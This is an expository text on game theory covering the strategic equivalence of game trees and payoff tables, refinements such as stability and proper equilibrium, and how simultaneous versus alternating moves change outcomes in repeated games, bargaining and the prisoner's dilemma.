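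In *On the Strategic Equivalence of Extensive Form Games*, Elmes and Reny (1994) argue that inflation and deflation change a game's strategic features. The forgetful player from the previous section, who needed two matching choices, could guarantee himself only 1/4 by randomizing independently at each choice. If he remembered his first choice, he could randomize the first time, repeat that choice the second time, and guarantee himself 1/2. The reduced table is the same in both cases.

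Elmes and Reny showed that the theorem doesn't need this change. Swapping, merging and a modified way of adding superfluous moves are enough to connect any two finite trees that have perfect recall and the same reduced table, without passing through a tree where someone forgets. In *The strategic equivalence of extensive form games revisited*, Kasberger (2013) derived the result again in a different formal framework. In *Behavioral equivalence of extensive game structures*, Battigalli, Leonetti and Maccheroni (2020) find the restriction to perfect recall appealing because memory, like preferences, is a trait of the players and not part of the rules.

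### Two trees with one table and different solutions

As the game with Large and Small entry showed, merging two consecutive moves can change which solutions a tree has. In this game, player 1 can stay out or enter, and if he enters, he picks T or B. Player 2 knows that player 1 has entered but can't see whether he picked T or B.

```
Player 1
├── Out ──> (2, 2)
└── In ───> Player 1
            ├── T ──> Player 2 (set f)
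            │         ├── L ──> (3, 1)
            │         └── R ──> (1, 0)
            └── B ──> Player 2 (set f)
                      ├── L ──> (0, 0)
                      └── R ──> (0, 1)
```

The part of the game after player 1 chooses In is a subgame. There, T gives player 1 more than B whatever player 2 does, so he picks T, and her best reply is L. He gets 3, which is more than the 2 from staying out, so he enters. These choices form the only subgame-perfect equilibrium.

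Here is the same game with his two moves merged:

```
Player 1
├── Out ──> (2, 2)
├── T ────> Player 2 (set g)
│           ├── L ──> (3, 1)
│           └── R ──> (1, 0)
└── B ────> Player 2 (set g)
            ├── L ──> (0, 0)
            └── R ──> (0, 1)
```

Both trees have this reduced table:

| Player 1 | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| Out | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| T | 3, 1 | 1, 0 |
| B | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

In the merged tree, entering with T and L is still a sequential equilibrium, but so is Out with R. Suppose player 1 means to stay out, and his mistakes lead to B twice as often as to T. If player 2 gets to move, she thinks B has probability 2/3, so she plans to play R, which gives her 2/3 on average, rather than L, which gives her 1/3. Player 1 would then get only 1 from T, so he stays out.

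The two trees differ in the mistakes they allow. In the split tree, player 1 can enter by mistake and then pick T on purpose, so player 2 expects T. In the merged tree, player 1 can pick B by mistake, and sequential equilibrium puts no limit on how likely that is compared with picking T by mistake.

### Solutions that ignore the drawing

Kohlberg and Mertens (1986), in *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria*, blamed this problem on the solutions, not the table. They listed three conditions that seemed necessary for a self-enforcing solution: backward induction, iterated dominance and invariance. Invariance means that trees with the same reduced table must have the same solutions.

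Iterated dominance solves the example without a tree. B is worse than T for player 1 in both columns, so we can delete it. Against the remaining rows, R is never better than L for player 2 and is worse against T, so we can delete R too. With only L left, player 1 gets 3 from T and 2 from Out.

Unfortunately, the order of deletion can matter when some of the strategies are only weakly dominated. Hillas and Kohlberg give this example:

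| Player 1 | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Middle | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Middle and Bottom are both worse than Top. If the modeller deletes Bottom first, Left becomes at least as good as Right in every remaining row, so the modeller deletes Right and player 1 gets 2. If the modeller deletes Middle first, Left is deleted for the same reason and player 1 gets 1, so no single equilibrium survives both orders of deletion.

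Kohlberg and Mertens therefore defined a solution as a set of equilibria. Roughly, a set is stable if the game still has an equilibrium near it whenever small mistakes are added to the players' strategies, and no smaller set has this property. This test covers every pattern of small mistakes, whereas a sequential equilibrium needs only one pattern to support its beliefs. Out with R fails the test because, if mistakes lead to T more often than to B, player 2 prefers L, and player 1 then wants to enter.

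They also went further than Thompson, who merged plans with identical payoffs, by removing as redundant any plan whose payoffs match those of a mixture of other plans. This can rule out equilibria that looked reasonable. Suppose player 1 can stay out, which gives the players 2 each, or enter a game where both choose High or Low at the same time. Each gets 3 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low, and 0 if they differ. Staying out is subgame perfect if both would choose Low after entry.

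Suppose player 1 has a third option after entry, a weighted coin. With probability 3/4 both players get 2, as if he had stayed out, and otherwise he plays High. The coin gives each player 2.25 on average if player 2 chooses High and 1.5 if she chooses Low. He could have tossed such a coin himself before the game, so by Kohlberg and Mertens's standard the option adds nothing. But the coin gives him more than Low whatever player 2 does, so he never chooses Low after entering. Player 2 does better with High against either of his remaining options. The only equilibrium after entry is now for both to choose High, so player 1 enters. A solution that satisfies both backward induction and this broader invariance must therefore exclude staying out in the original game too.

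An informal argument known as forward induction supports the same conclusion. A player who gives up 2 to enter must be hoping for 3, so player 2 should expect High.

A simpler way to get backward induction from a table is to assume that if one mistake would lower a player's payoff more than another, the player makes it much less often. Myerson called the resulting solution proper equilibrium. In the table with Out, T and B, playing B by mistake always lowers player 1's payoff more than playing T by mistake, so player 2 expects T and plays L. Eric van Damme proved in 1984 that a proper equilibrium of a table gives a sequential equilibrium in every tree with that table. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger, in *Reduced Normal Forms Are Not Extensive Forms*, consider this a major advance and acknowledge that it supports the sufficiency principle. They add that a stronger version of stability, which Mertens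 proposed in 1989, always includes a proper equilibrium.

*Axiomatic Equilibrium Selection* (2025) starts from three axioms. The first is that every solution must include a quasi-perfect equilibrium, a refinement of sequential equilibrium that represents backward induction. The other two are that solutions must stay the same when the modeller adds irrelevant strategies or irrelevant players. The paper proves that, except for special payoffs, any theory that satisfies the axioms selects from a tree's stable outcomes.

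### Finding subgames inside a table

In *Extensive Form Reasoning in Normal Form Games*, Mailath, Swinkels and Samuelson (1993) recover subgames and information sets from the reduced table itself. They use strategic independence, which means a player can choose how to respond in one situation without affecting how she responds in others.

A table passes the test for a given group of player 1's strategies if, for any two of player 2's plans, she also has a plan that gives the same payoffs as the first when he plays a strategy in the group and the same payoffs as the second when he plays one outside it. The full table for X and Y passes for the group containing only X, because each combination of a reply to X and a reply to Y is one of her four plans. The smaller table, where she can't see his move, fails because she has no plan to play A after X and B after Y.

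In the table with Out, T and B, T and B pass the test as a group. Player 2's plans all give the same payoffs against Out, so she can pick any reply to T and B without changing the payoffs from Out. Those two rows therefore form a subgame within the table. Its only equilibrium is T and L, which eliminates Out in both the merged tree and the split one. Mailath and colleagues use such structures to define counterparts of subgame perfection, sequential equilibrium and forward induction entirely within the table.

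Their approach fits a player who thinks, "My choice matters only if he enters, so I should choose as if he has." She can reason this way in a simultaneous game too. But supposing he has entered may not be the same as seeing him enter. A player who sees a surprising move may start to doubt that the other player is rational, as in the centipede game. A player who is fixing a plan in advance hasn't seen a surprising move, though she can try to work out what she would think if she did.

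### What ties can hide

In the reduced table, two strategies look the same whether they lead to the same ending or to different endings with the same payoffs. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger show why this matters by writing endings in the cells instead of payoffs. Their example is a short centipede game where player 1 can stop or pass, then player 2 can stop or pass, and then player 1 chooses again.

| Player 1 | Player 2 stops | Player 2 passes |
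|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | Ending 1 | Ending 1 |
| Passes, then stops | Ending 2 | Ending 3 |
| Passes twice | Ending 2 | Ending 4 |

This is the game's reduced table, and it is not the full table of any tree. A tree with this full table would give Player 1 exactly three plans, so he would have a single three-way decision, since two separate decisions give at least four plans. Ending 2 appears in two rows, but it would appear in only one if the path to it went through this decision, and in all three rows of the first column if the path avoided it.

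The problem is hidden when the cells contain payoffs. A modeller can always draw a simultaneous tree with six ends and give some of them equal payoffs, but the ties are then a coincidence rather than a result of the rules. Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger conclude that rebuilding the original tree requires information about which strategies were merged, and that this casts doubt on whether the reduced table is sufficient.

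Theorists who model learning often study "generic" tables, whose payoffs have no ties, and reasonably treat ties as rare accidents. Ties are common in tables that come from trees, because most trees have fewer endings than their tables have cells, so some cells share an ending and its payoffs. A theorem about generic tables may therefore not apply to a table that comes from a tree.

The entry game shows what can go wrong. Imagine a large group of entrants and a large group of incumbents who meet in random pairs and gradually switch to whatever earns more. Let $x$ be the share of entrants who come in and $y$ the share of incumbents who plan to fight. In a standard model, the shares change at the rates

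$$\dot{x} = x(1-x)(2-3y), \qquad \dot{y} = -x\,y(1-y).$$

The second rate contains $x$ because planning to fight lowers an incumbent's payoff only if it meets an entrant who comes in. As entry becomes rarer, incumbents have less reason to drop this empty threat. If 10% of entrants come in at the start and 90% of incumbents plan to fight, entry dies out while about 88.5% of incumbents still plan to fight.

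The tie breaks if an incumbent that plans to fight loses 0.1 when the entrant stays out. Incumbents then gradually give up the plan even without entry, and in the long run every entrant comes in. The tie belongs to the rules of the game, because in the original tree the incumbent makes no choice after Out. A modeller who has only the table might miss this and think the small change harmless. As Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger point out, changing payoffs cell by cell makes sense only if everyone moves at once. Changing the payoffs at the ends of the tree preserves the ties.

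Learning can still lead to backward induction. Ross Cressman and Karl Schlag in 1998, and Sergiu Hart in 1999, identified conditions under which evolutionary processes select it. In the example, a small but steady rate of mistaken entry would keep moving incumbents toward accommodating, unless the incumbents' own mistakes counteracted this.

### Comparing endings instead of payoffs

Battigalli and colleagues define a stricter kind of equivalence that ignores payoffs, so accidental ties don't affect it. Two trees are behaviourally equivalent if, apart from labels, the players have the same reduced strategies in both trees and each combination of these strategies leads to the same ending in both.

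They prove that two trees are equivalent in this sense exactly when one can be turned into the other through two kinds of change and their reverses. The first merges consecutive moves by the same player. The second swaps moves that the players can't observe, or puts both players at a single node. The theorem covers finite trees with perfect recall and no chance moves. Adding a superfluous move isn't allowed because it creates extra endings.

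The entry game and its simultaneous version are therefore different games, even though they have the same payoff table. The entry tree has three endings. The simultaneous version has four, because staying out counts as two endings, one where the incumbent plans to fight and one where it plans to accommodate. In the game with Out, T and B, the split and merged trees are equivalent and have five endings each. If player 2 instead chooses without knowing whether player 1 has stayed out, the result is again a different game, with six endings.

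Battigalli and colleagues also show that a tree can be rebuilt from a reduced table of endings, apart from these two kinds of change. To find who can move first, they look for a player whose strategies split into groups that share no endings. In the table for the short centipede, player 1's first row leads only to Ending 1, and his other rows lead only to Endings 2, 3 and 4. He can therefore move first, choosing between stopping and passing. Player 2 can't, because both of her columns contain Ending 1. Once player 1 has passed, player 2's columns share no endings, so she moves next. If she passes, player 1's last two rows separate Ending 3 from Ending 4, and he makes the final choice.

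This recovers the original centipede from the table that Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger used. The results are compatible because Alós-Ferrer and Ritzberger asked for a tree whose full table matches, while the rebuilt tree has a fourth plan for player 1 that disappears when duplicate plans are merged. A modeller therefore most needs to keep a record of which cells lead to the same ending, which an ordinary payoff table doesn't include.

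### Which solutions are safe

A solution is safe under a change if the change never affects its predictions. Battigalli and colleagues sort the main solutions roughly as follows:

| Solution | Swapping unobserved moves | Merging or splitting a player's consecutive moves | Any change that keeps the reduced table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium, iterated dominance, strategic stability | Safe | Safe | Safe |
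| Rationalizability in trees, including common strong belief in rationality | Safe | Safe | Not safe |
| Subgame-perfect and perfect equilibrium | Safe | Not safe | Not safe |

The theories in the middle row require each player's plan to be best at every information set the plan itself can reach. They select T and L in both the split and merged trees, because a player 2 who tries to explain player 1's entry as rational can rule out B. But their predictions differ between the entry game and its simultaneous version. In the tree, the incumbent must choose its best response to entry, so it accommodates. In the simultaneous version, an incumbent that is sure the entrant will stay out may plan to fight.

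Some solutions are even more sensitive. Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, which drops sequential equilibrium's limits on beliefs at unreached information sets, can change when the modeller swaps the order of unobserved moves. The predictions of theories in which some players choose at random can change when the modeller merges duplicate strategies. However, Battigalli proves that one such theory, the cognitive-hierarchy model, gives the same predictions for all trees with the same full table.

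Liu (2019), in *Compactification of Extensive Game Structures and Backward Dominance Procedure*, explains why even swapping the order of two moves can matter. Some theories assume that players expect rational choices in the future but don't restrict what they believe about past choices. In the split tree above, player 1 picks T or B before player 2 moves, so under such a theory she may believe that he picked B, and play R. If the modeller swaps these two moves, player 1 chooses after her, so she expects him to pick T and plays L.

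Liu therefore disagrees with Kohlberg and Mertens's view that such changes are irrelevant to correct decisions. A swap can also leave one information set both before and after another, in which case these theories can't be applied. Liu identifies a restricted kind of swap that avoids this problem.

Theorists also disagree about whether a solution must be invariant, meaning that it stays the same under certain changes to the game tree. Kohlberg and Mertens required invariance. Battigalli and colleagues consider it an interesting property that a solution may or may not have, and think solutions need a separate justification. They also point out that players may not regard two orders of unobserved moves as equivalent, since only the first mover can worry about being spied on. In *Transformations of Games*, Perea (2001) considers invariance desirable if one believes that these changes preserve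 the game's strategic features.

In 1992 Giacomo Bonanno proposed calling two trees equivalent if rational players would make the same choices in both. In *Game Equivalence* (2009), Isaac objects that this begs the question, because a modeller has to decide how to represent a situation before asking what rational players would do in it. Isaac argues that two games are equivalent only with respect to some chosen property, such as having the same reduced table, and that the mathematics doesn't determine which property matters.

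A modeller who uses subgame perfection or sequential equilibrium should therefore try merging and splitting a player's consecutive moves, then solve the tree again. If the answer changes, the modeller has to check how the player really decides. The split tree fits a firm that enters a market and designs its product a year later, because even if it enters by mistake, it still has time to choose the better design. The merged tree fits a firm that must build a specialised factory to enter.

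## Modelling several rounds, with moves made together or in turns

In many games the players act at the same time, see the result, and then act again. In the card game Goofspiel, for example, both players secretly choose a card to bid for a prize, reveal their bids, and move on to the next prize. A modeller can draw such a game as a tree with a payoff table at each node. Each cell either gives the final payoffs or leads to another table. Lisý, Kovařík and colleagues (2013), in *Convergence of Monte Carlo Tree Search in Simultaneous Move Games*, note that these are sometimes called "stacked matrix games", and give Goofspiel and some pursuit games as examples.

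### Solving the tables from the end

Backward induction works here too, but the modeller solves a table at each node instead of picking a branch. In a two-player zero-sum game, every table has a single value. The modeller can therefore write the value of a later table in the cell that leads to it, as Kovařík and Lisý explain in *Analysis of Hannan Consistent Selection for Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2017).

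The following game has up to two rounds, and the payoffs shown are the row player's. If the players choose Up and Left in the first round, they play a second round using table S.

| First round | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | go to S | 1 |
| Down | 1 | 0 |

| Table S | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 3 | −1 |
| Down | −1 | 1 |

We solve S first. If the row player picks Up with probability $p$, she averages $4p - 1$ against Left and $1 - 2p$ against Right. The column player will choose whichever gives her less, so she does best to make the two equal, at $p = 1/3$. She then gets 1/3 against either column. Because the table is symmetric, the column player can hold her to 1/3 by picking Left with probability 1/3, so S is worth 1/3.

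With 1/3 in the top left cell of the first table, the row player averages $1 - \tfrac{2}{3}p$ against Left and $p$ against Right. These are equal at $p = 3/5$, so the whole game has value 3/5. As a check, the players reach S with probability $\tfrac{3}{5} \times \tfrac{3}{5} = \tfrac{9}{25}$, and with probability 12/25 they reach one of the two cells with payoff 1. The average payoff is $\tfrac{9}{25} \times \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{12}{25} = \tfrac{3}{5}$.

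### Why taking turns gives only bounds

Both rounds need mixed strategies. Having one player move first in each round, in full view of the other, would change the game. The tree would then have perfect information, and ordinary backward induction would solve it without mixed strategies.

Suppose the row player always moves first. In S, the column player can answer either row with a column that gives her −1, so S is worth −1. In the first round, Up could leave her with −1, while Down leaves her with at least 0, so she picks Down and gets 0. If the column player always moves first, he picks Right in S, because Left would let her take 3 and Right only 1. S is then worth 1, and she can get 1 in the first round whichever column he picks.

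| Who moves first | Value of S | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|
| Row player in both rounds | −1 | 0 |
| Nobody | 1/3 | 3/5 |
| Column player in both rounds | 1 | 1 |
| Row player, then column player | 1 | 1 |
| Column player, then row player | −1 | 1 |

As in a single zero-sum table, a player never gains over several rounds by moving first and being seen. If the row player goes first in the last tables, their values are no higher than with simultaneous moves. In an earlier table, neither a smaller number in a cell nor making her go first can raise the value. Working back to the root therefore shows that 0 is a lower bound on the true value. The same argument for the column player shows that 1 is an upper bound.

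The modeller can't tell from the bounds alone where the value lies between them. Here it is 3/5, which isn't the midpoint. If the two bounds are equal, they give the exact value, as happens, for example, when every table has a saddle point in pure strategies.

If the players take turns going first, the error in one round can raise the result while the error in the other lowers it, so the result is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. In this game, the result is 1 whichever player goes first in the first round, which is too high by 2/5.

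The row player can still use her plan from the tree in which she always leads. Choosing Down guarantees her 0 even if the moves are simultaneous, though mixing would guarantee her 3/5 on average. She can't use her plan from the other tree, because it depends on a column she hasn't seen.

### Translating between the two forms

To write simultaneous rounds as an ordinary tree, put either player first in each round and join the other player's nodes. The example becomes:

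```
Row player
├── Up ───> Column player (set h)
│           ├── Left ───> Row player
│           │             ├── Up ───> Column player (set k)
│           │             │           ├── Left ───> 3
│           │             │           └── Right ──> −1
│           │             └── Down ─> Column player (set k)
│           │                         ├── Left ───> −1
│           │                         └── Right ──> 1
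│           └── Right ──> 1
└── Down ─> Column player (set h)
            ├── Left ───> 1
            └── Right ──> 0
```

This translation keeps the game the same, but it adds nodes and an arbitrary order of moves within each round. It also makes the rounds harder to see, because the modeller has to notice that the row player's second node starts a subgame. Software that treats every information set alike may not detect the subgame.

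The reverse translation turns a game with moves in turn into a stacked one. At each node, the player who is waiting gets a single action, Pass. If the row player moves first in S and the column player sees her move, the one table becomes three:

| First step | Pass |
|---|---|
| Up | go to the table after Up |
| Down | go to the table after Down |

| After Up | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 3 | −1 |

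| After Down | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | −1 | 1 |

A player with only one action has no choice to make, so Pass doesn't affect the strategy. This is why results about stacked games, such as those of Kovařík and Lisý, also apply to games of perfect information. Adding Pass moves makes the game longer and requires more tables. If payoffs lose value with each step, the modeller also has to adjust the discount, since a round that took one step now takes two.

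The modeller can solve the stacked form one round at a time because both players see the result of each round before the next begins, so each table starts a subgame. If a result stays hidden, some later tables belong to the same information set, and the modeller can't replace each one with its own value. Solving such games requires the methods for large trees with hidden information.

Merging everything into one payoff table would also lose the rounds, and the table would be enormous. Suppose there are four rounds, each player has two actions per round, and every pair of actions leads to a new table. The stacked form has 85 small tables. In the single payoff table, each player has 32,768 strategies even after the modeller merges duplicates, so the table has more than a billion cells. According to Lisý and colleagues, backward induction solves stacked zero-sum games exactly in polynomial time,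 meaning the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the game's size.

### When a later table has several equilibria

Outside zero-sum games, a later round's payoff table can have several equilibria with different payoffs. The players can then choose among these equilibria based on what happened in earlier rounds.

Suppose two players play the prisoner's dilemma once, see the result, and then play the High and Low game, with the same payoffs as before. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. In the High and Low game, each gets 3 if both choose High, 1 if both choose Low and 0 if their choices differ. The players expect to choose High if both cooperated and Low otherwise. If both cooperate, each gets $2 + 3 = 5$ in total, while a lone defector gets $3 + 1 = 4$, so both cooperate. The threat to choose Low is credible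 because neither player gains by choosing High alone.

If the players take turns in the second round, that round no longer has a bad equilibrium, so they lose the threat that made cooperation possible. Whoever moves first will choose High whatever happened in the first round, because the other will see it and match it. Both then get 3 in the second round, so each defects in the first and ends up with $1 + 3 = 4$.

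This kind of dependence on the past grows when play has no last round. The "folk theorem" states that, if a simultaneous game repeats forever and the players are patient, a very wide range of payoffs can arise in equilibrium, including poor ones. Backward induction must start from a last round, so it can't be used in such games, and even the existence of an equilibrium may need proof. *Non-alternating mean payoff games* (2025) studies players who move around graphs and care about their long-run average payoff. If they take turns, an equilibrium exists because they can play well by looking only at the current position. For simultaneous moves, the paper proves that an equilibrium exists assuming the graphs are irreducible, which roughly means that a player can get from any position to any other.

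### Repeated coordination

Lagunoff and Matsui (1996) showed in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games* (published in *Econometrica* in 1997) that taking turns can remove all the poor equilibria. They studied pure coordination games, in which the players' payoffs are always equal. After both players choose their first actions at the same time, player 1 can revise his action in odd periods and player 2 can revise hers in even periods. Each action stays in force until that player's next turn, and the players get payoffs in every period.

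Suppose the players repeat the High and Low game, and a payoff one period later counts $\delta$ times as much, where $\delta$ is between 0 and 1. With simultaneous moves, both choosing Low forever is an equilibrium however patient they are. A player who tries High alone gets 0 for that round and gains nothing later if both still expect Low.

With turns, consider what happens once both are playing High. Let $v$ be the lowest average payoff that any subgame-perfect equilibrium gives from then on. (The average weights each period by $\delta$, so a constant 3 averages 3.) The player who can revise has the option of keeping High, which gives 3 now and leaves both at High for the next period. Therefore

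$$v \ge (1-\delta) \times 3 + \delta v,$$

which simplifies to $v \ge 3$. No payoff is higher than 3, so they stay at High forever.

If both are playing Low, the player who can revise may switch to High. This gives 0 for one period, and the other player then switches too, since that leads to 3 in every later period. Switching is worth $3\delta$ on average, compared with 1 from staying at Low forever, so it is better if $\delta$ is above 1/3. Waiting one period for the other to switch gives $(1-\delta) + 3\delta^2$, which is also less than $3\delta$ when $\delta$ is above 1/3. At $\delta = 0.9$, switching is worth 2.7, waiting is worth 2.53, and staying at Low is worth 1.

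Players have many chances to change their choices in both versions. With turns, however, player 2 responds to a High that is already in place and will remain there while she moves, so she doesn't have to guess whether player 1 will choose it again. Punishing him for choosing High doesn't work, because their payoffs are identical and she would lose as much as he does. Lagunoff and Matsui show that the result also holds for more players and for random revision times, provided that no two players can revise at once. Their earlier paper, *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (1995), describes the large number of equilibria in some repeated games as an artifact of assuming synchronised moves.

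The result is fragile for very patient players. Prajit Dutta's 1995 folk theorem applies to most games with alternating moves, but not to pure coordination games, because their payoffs are perfectly aligned. If the players agree on the best outcome but their other payoffs differ even slightly, a wide range of payoffs can again occur in equilibrium as $\delta$ approaches 1. Very impatient players can also get stuck at Low, because they won't accept a loss now for a gain later.

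Lagunoff and Matsui give a condition that guarantees the best outcome even when payoffs are not identical. If each player gets 3 from the best outcome, 0 from the worst and at most 1 from any other, the condition holds when $\delta$, the weight players put on the next period, is between 1/3 and 1/2. A modeller who relies on turn-taking to select an equilibrium therefore needs a realistic estimate of $\delta$.

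Calcagno, Lovo and colleagues (2018) studied games in which the players can revise their intended actions at separate random times before a deadline. When one outcome is best for everybody, it is the only equilibrium outcome. Games such as the battle of the sexes, where the players disagree about which equilibrium is better, also have only one equilibrium outcome, except for special payoffs. That outcome depends on the payoffs and on how often each player gets to revise.

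### Alternating offers

Bargaining is another case where simultaneous moves leave the result undetermined. In *Perfect equilibria in simultaneous-offers bargaining* (1990), two players who must divide a pie of size 1 make offers at the same time in each period. If the offers are compatible, the players trade and split the difference. Otherwise they try again in the next period.

Any division can be an equilibrium under these rules. Suppose player 1 always demands 0.7 and player 2 always demands 0.3. A player who asks for more delays the agreement and gets the same share later, when it is worth less, while a player who asks for less gets a smaller share. The same reasoning applies to any other pair of demands that adds up to 1.

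In Rubinstein's (1982) *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, the players take turns instead. Player 1 proposes a division and player 2 accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, she makes the next proposal one period later, and they can continue like this forever. Each period of delay multiplies the value of a share by $\delta_1$ for player 1 and $\delta_2$ for player 2. There is only one subgame-perfect division. Rasmusen (2001) traces an easier proof than Rubinstein's to Avner Shaked and John Sutton.

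Let $M_1$ be the most player 1 can get in any subgame-perfect equilibrium when it is his turn to propose, and let $m_2$ be the least player 2 can get when it is her turn.

1. Player 2 can get at least $m_2$ by waiting a period, so she rejects any offer below $\delta_2 m_2$. Player 1 can therefore keep at most $1 - \delta_2 m_2$. (He gets even less if she rejects his offer.)
2. When player 2 proposes, player 1 can't get more than $M_1$ by waiting, so he accepts any offer above $\delta_1 M_1$. Player 2 can therefore secure $1 - \delta_1 M_1$, and $m_2$ is at least that much.
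3. Putting these together gives $M_1 \le 1 - \delta_2(1 - \delta_1 M_1)$, and so

$$M_1 \le \frac{1-\delta_2}{1-\delta_1\delta_2}.$$

4. Repeating the steps with "most" and "least" exchanged shows that player 1 can't get less than this amount either.

Player 1 therefore gets exactly this share, player 2 gets the rest, and they agree at once. If both discount factors are 0.9, player 1 gets $10/19$, or about 53%. If player 2 is less patient, with a factor of 0.8, player 1 gets $5/7$, or about 71%. As two equally patient players become more patient, the advantage of proposing first shrinks and the division approaches an equal split. Rubinstein also considered players who pay a fixed cost for every period of delay. If player 1's cost is lower than player 2's, he gets the whole pie, and if it is higher, he gets only an amount equal to player 2's cost.

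The other divisions disappear because the player who responds is answering a definite offer. She can threaten to reject anything below 60%, but if player 1 offers 55%, she has to compare that with what she would get by waiting. When both players make demands at once, each demand only has to be a best reply to what that player expects the other to demand.

Adding simultaneous moves to the alternating-offers model can undo the result. In Busch and Wen (1995), *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, the players earn payoffs from an ordinary payoff table in each period without an agreement. If they are patient enough, the game can again have many equilibria, some with delays. In Miettinen and Perea (2015), *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining*, both players visibly and simultaneously commit to a share before each offer. This model has a single equilibrium outcome, but it favours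 the second mover. With a very long horizon and almost costless commitment, the first proposer gets $\delta/(1+\delta)$ and the other player $1/(1+\delta)$, the reverse of Rubinstein's division for equally patient players. A modeller who uses the alternating-offers formula should therefore check what simultaneous moves the players can make between offers.

### The alternating prisoner's dilemma

Favours usually go one way at a time. Researchers model this by letting players take turns choosing whether to give up $c$ so that the other gains a larger benefit $b$. *Forgiver triumphs in alternating Prisoner's Dilemma* (2013) points out that any two consecutive moves have the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector gets $b$, two cooperators get $b - c$ each, two defectors get 0, and a lone cooperator loses $c$.

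Much of this research concerns memory-one strategies, which depend only on each player's latest move. Three well-known ones show why timing matters when somebody makes a mistake:

- Tit-for-tat copies the other player's last move.
- Win-stay, lose-shift cooperates if the two players' last moves were the same, and defects if they differed.
- Firm-but-fair, also known as Forgiver, defects only if it cooperated last time and the other player defected.

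Suppose both players use the same strategy and have been cooperating, and then one defects by mistake.

| Strategy | What follows with simultaneous moves | What follows with moves in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | In each round one player defects and the other cooperates, swapping roles each time | Both defect from then on |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Both defect once, then both cooperate | Two defections, one cooperation, and so on in a cycle |
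| Firm-but-fair | In each round one player defects and the other cooperates, swapping roles each time | The other player defects once, then both cooperate |

Win-stay, lose-shift recovers from a mistaken defection in the simultaneous game because both players respond to the same round and return to cooperation together. When they move in turns, each player responds to a different pair of moves. After the mistaken defection, the other player sees two different moves and defects. The first player then sees two defections and cooperates, the other sees two different moves again and defects, and the cycle continues until one of them makes another mistake.

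In *Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints*, Park, Nowak and Hilbe (2022) worked out all the Nash equilibria in memory-one strategies for the infinitely repeated alternating game. When players make no mistakes, the strategies that sustain full cooperation are the same as in the simultaneous game. The only equilibria that disappear are those of "alternators", which cooperate in one round and defect in the next.

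Mistakes make a bigger difference. In the simultaneous game, win-stay, lose-shift can sustain cooperation. If the benefit is large enough and mistakes are rare, it is also evolutionarily stable, meaning that no rare alternative strategy can spread through a population that uses it. In the alternating game, every memory-one strategy that sustains cooperation has to randomise after both players have defected. With a benefit of 3, a cost of 1 and a 2% chance of a mistake, for example, the version of firm-but-fair that is an equilibrium cooperates after mutual defection about 65% of the time. This probability has to be exact, or either unconditional cooperation or tit-for-tat would do better against it. Even then, the strategy isn't evolutionarily stable, because strategies that do equally well can drift into the population.

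In Park and colleagues' simulations of evolving populations, the simultaneous and alternating games led to almost the same amount of cooperation when players made no mistakes. When players made mistakes, the alternating game led to less cooperation, most noticeably at moderate benefits and error rates. Irregular turns lowered cooperation further. *Autocratic strategies for alternating games* (2016) proves that zero-determinant strategies, which let one player force a linear relationship between the two players' payoffs, still exist when players alternate, whether the turns are strict or random.

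Sun, Su and Wang (2025), in *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions*, added an environment that the players' moves can switch between a rich and a poor state. Cooperation has a larger benefit in the rich state, and mutual cooperation leads to that state. In their simulations, moving in turns generally reduced cooperation, even without mistakes. The main exception was when a defection on the latest move always led to the poor state, and cooperation after a defection restored the rich state only with a low or moderate probability. Cooperation can also be very stable in that kind of environment. If the difference in benefit between the two states is larger than the cost of cooperating, every strategy that always continues mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

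Balabanova, Duong and Hilbe (2026), in *Adaptive dynamics of alternating prisoner's dilemma with memory N*, studied populations whose strategies change in small steps towards whatever earns more. Write $p_{CD}$ for the probability that a player cooperates after cooperating while the other defected, and similarly for the other three cases. For memory-one strategies in the alternating game, the two quantities

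$$(1-p_{CC})^2 + p_{DC}^2 \quad \text{and} \quad (1-p_{CD})^2 + p_{DD}^2$$

stay constant as the population evolves, whatever the payoffs. So if players become more likely to continue mutual cooperation, they must also become more likely to return to cooperation after defecting against a cooperator. The simultaneous game has no such simple constraint. Balabanova and colleagues conjecture that the two versions become more alike as players remember more rounds, because the one extra move that the second player has seen then makes up a smaller part of what each player knows.

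## Choosing a representation for computation

For games with perfect information, the tree is the best form for computation. Backward induction visits each node once, so its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Building the payoff table first would only add work, and the table can be far larger than the tree.

Hidden information makes it harder to choose between a game tree and a payoff table. The modeller can't work backward through the tree one node at a time, because the best action at an information set depends on how likely each of its nodes is, which depends on earlier choices. A payoff table avoids this problem because it has no nodes, but it may be far too large to store.

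### What a payoff table costs

For a two-player zero-sum table, the standard method is linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of variables under constraints that are also weighted sums. Let $a_{ij}$ be the row player's payoff and $x_i$ the probability that she plays row $i$. She solves

$$\max v \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i x_i a_{ij} \ge v \text{ for every column } j, \quad \sum_i x_i = 1, \quad x_i \ge 0.$$

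The largest possible $v$ is the value of the game. Computers can solve linear programs in polynomial time, so finding it is practical even for tables with thousands of rows.

*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) summarizes decades of research on how hard it is to find an equilibrium. Finding one takes polynomial time in two-player zero-sum games, but is PPAD-complete in other two-player games and FIXP-complete in games with more players. Problems in PPAD and FIXP always have a solution, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest of them.

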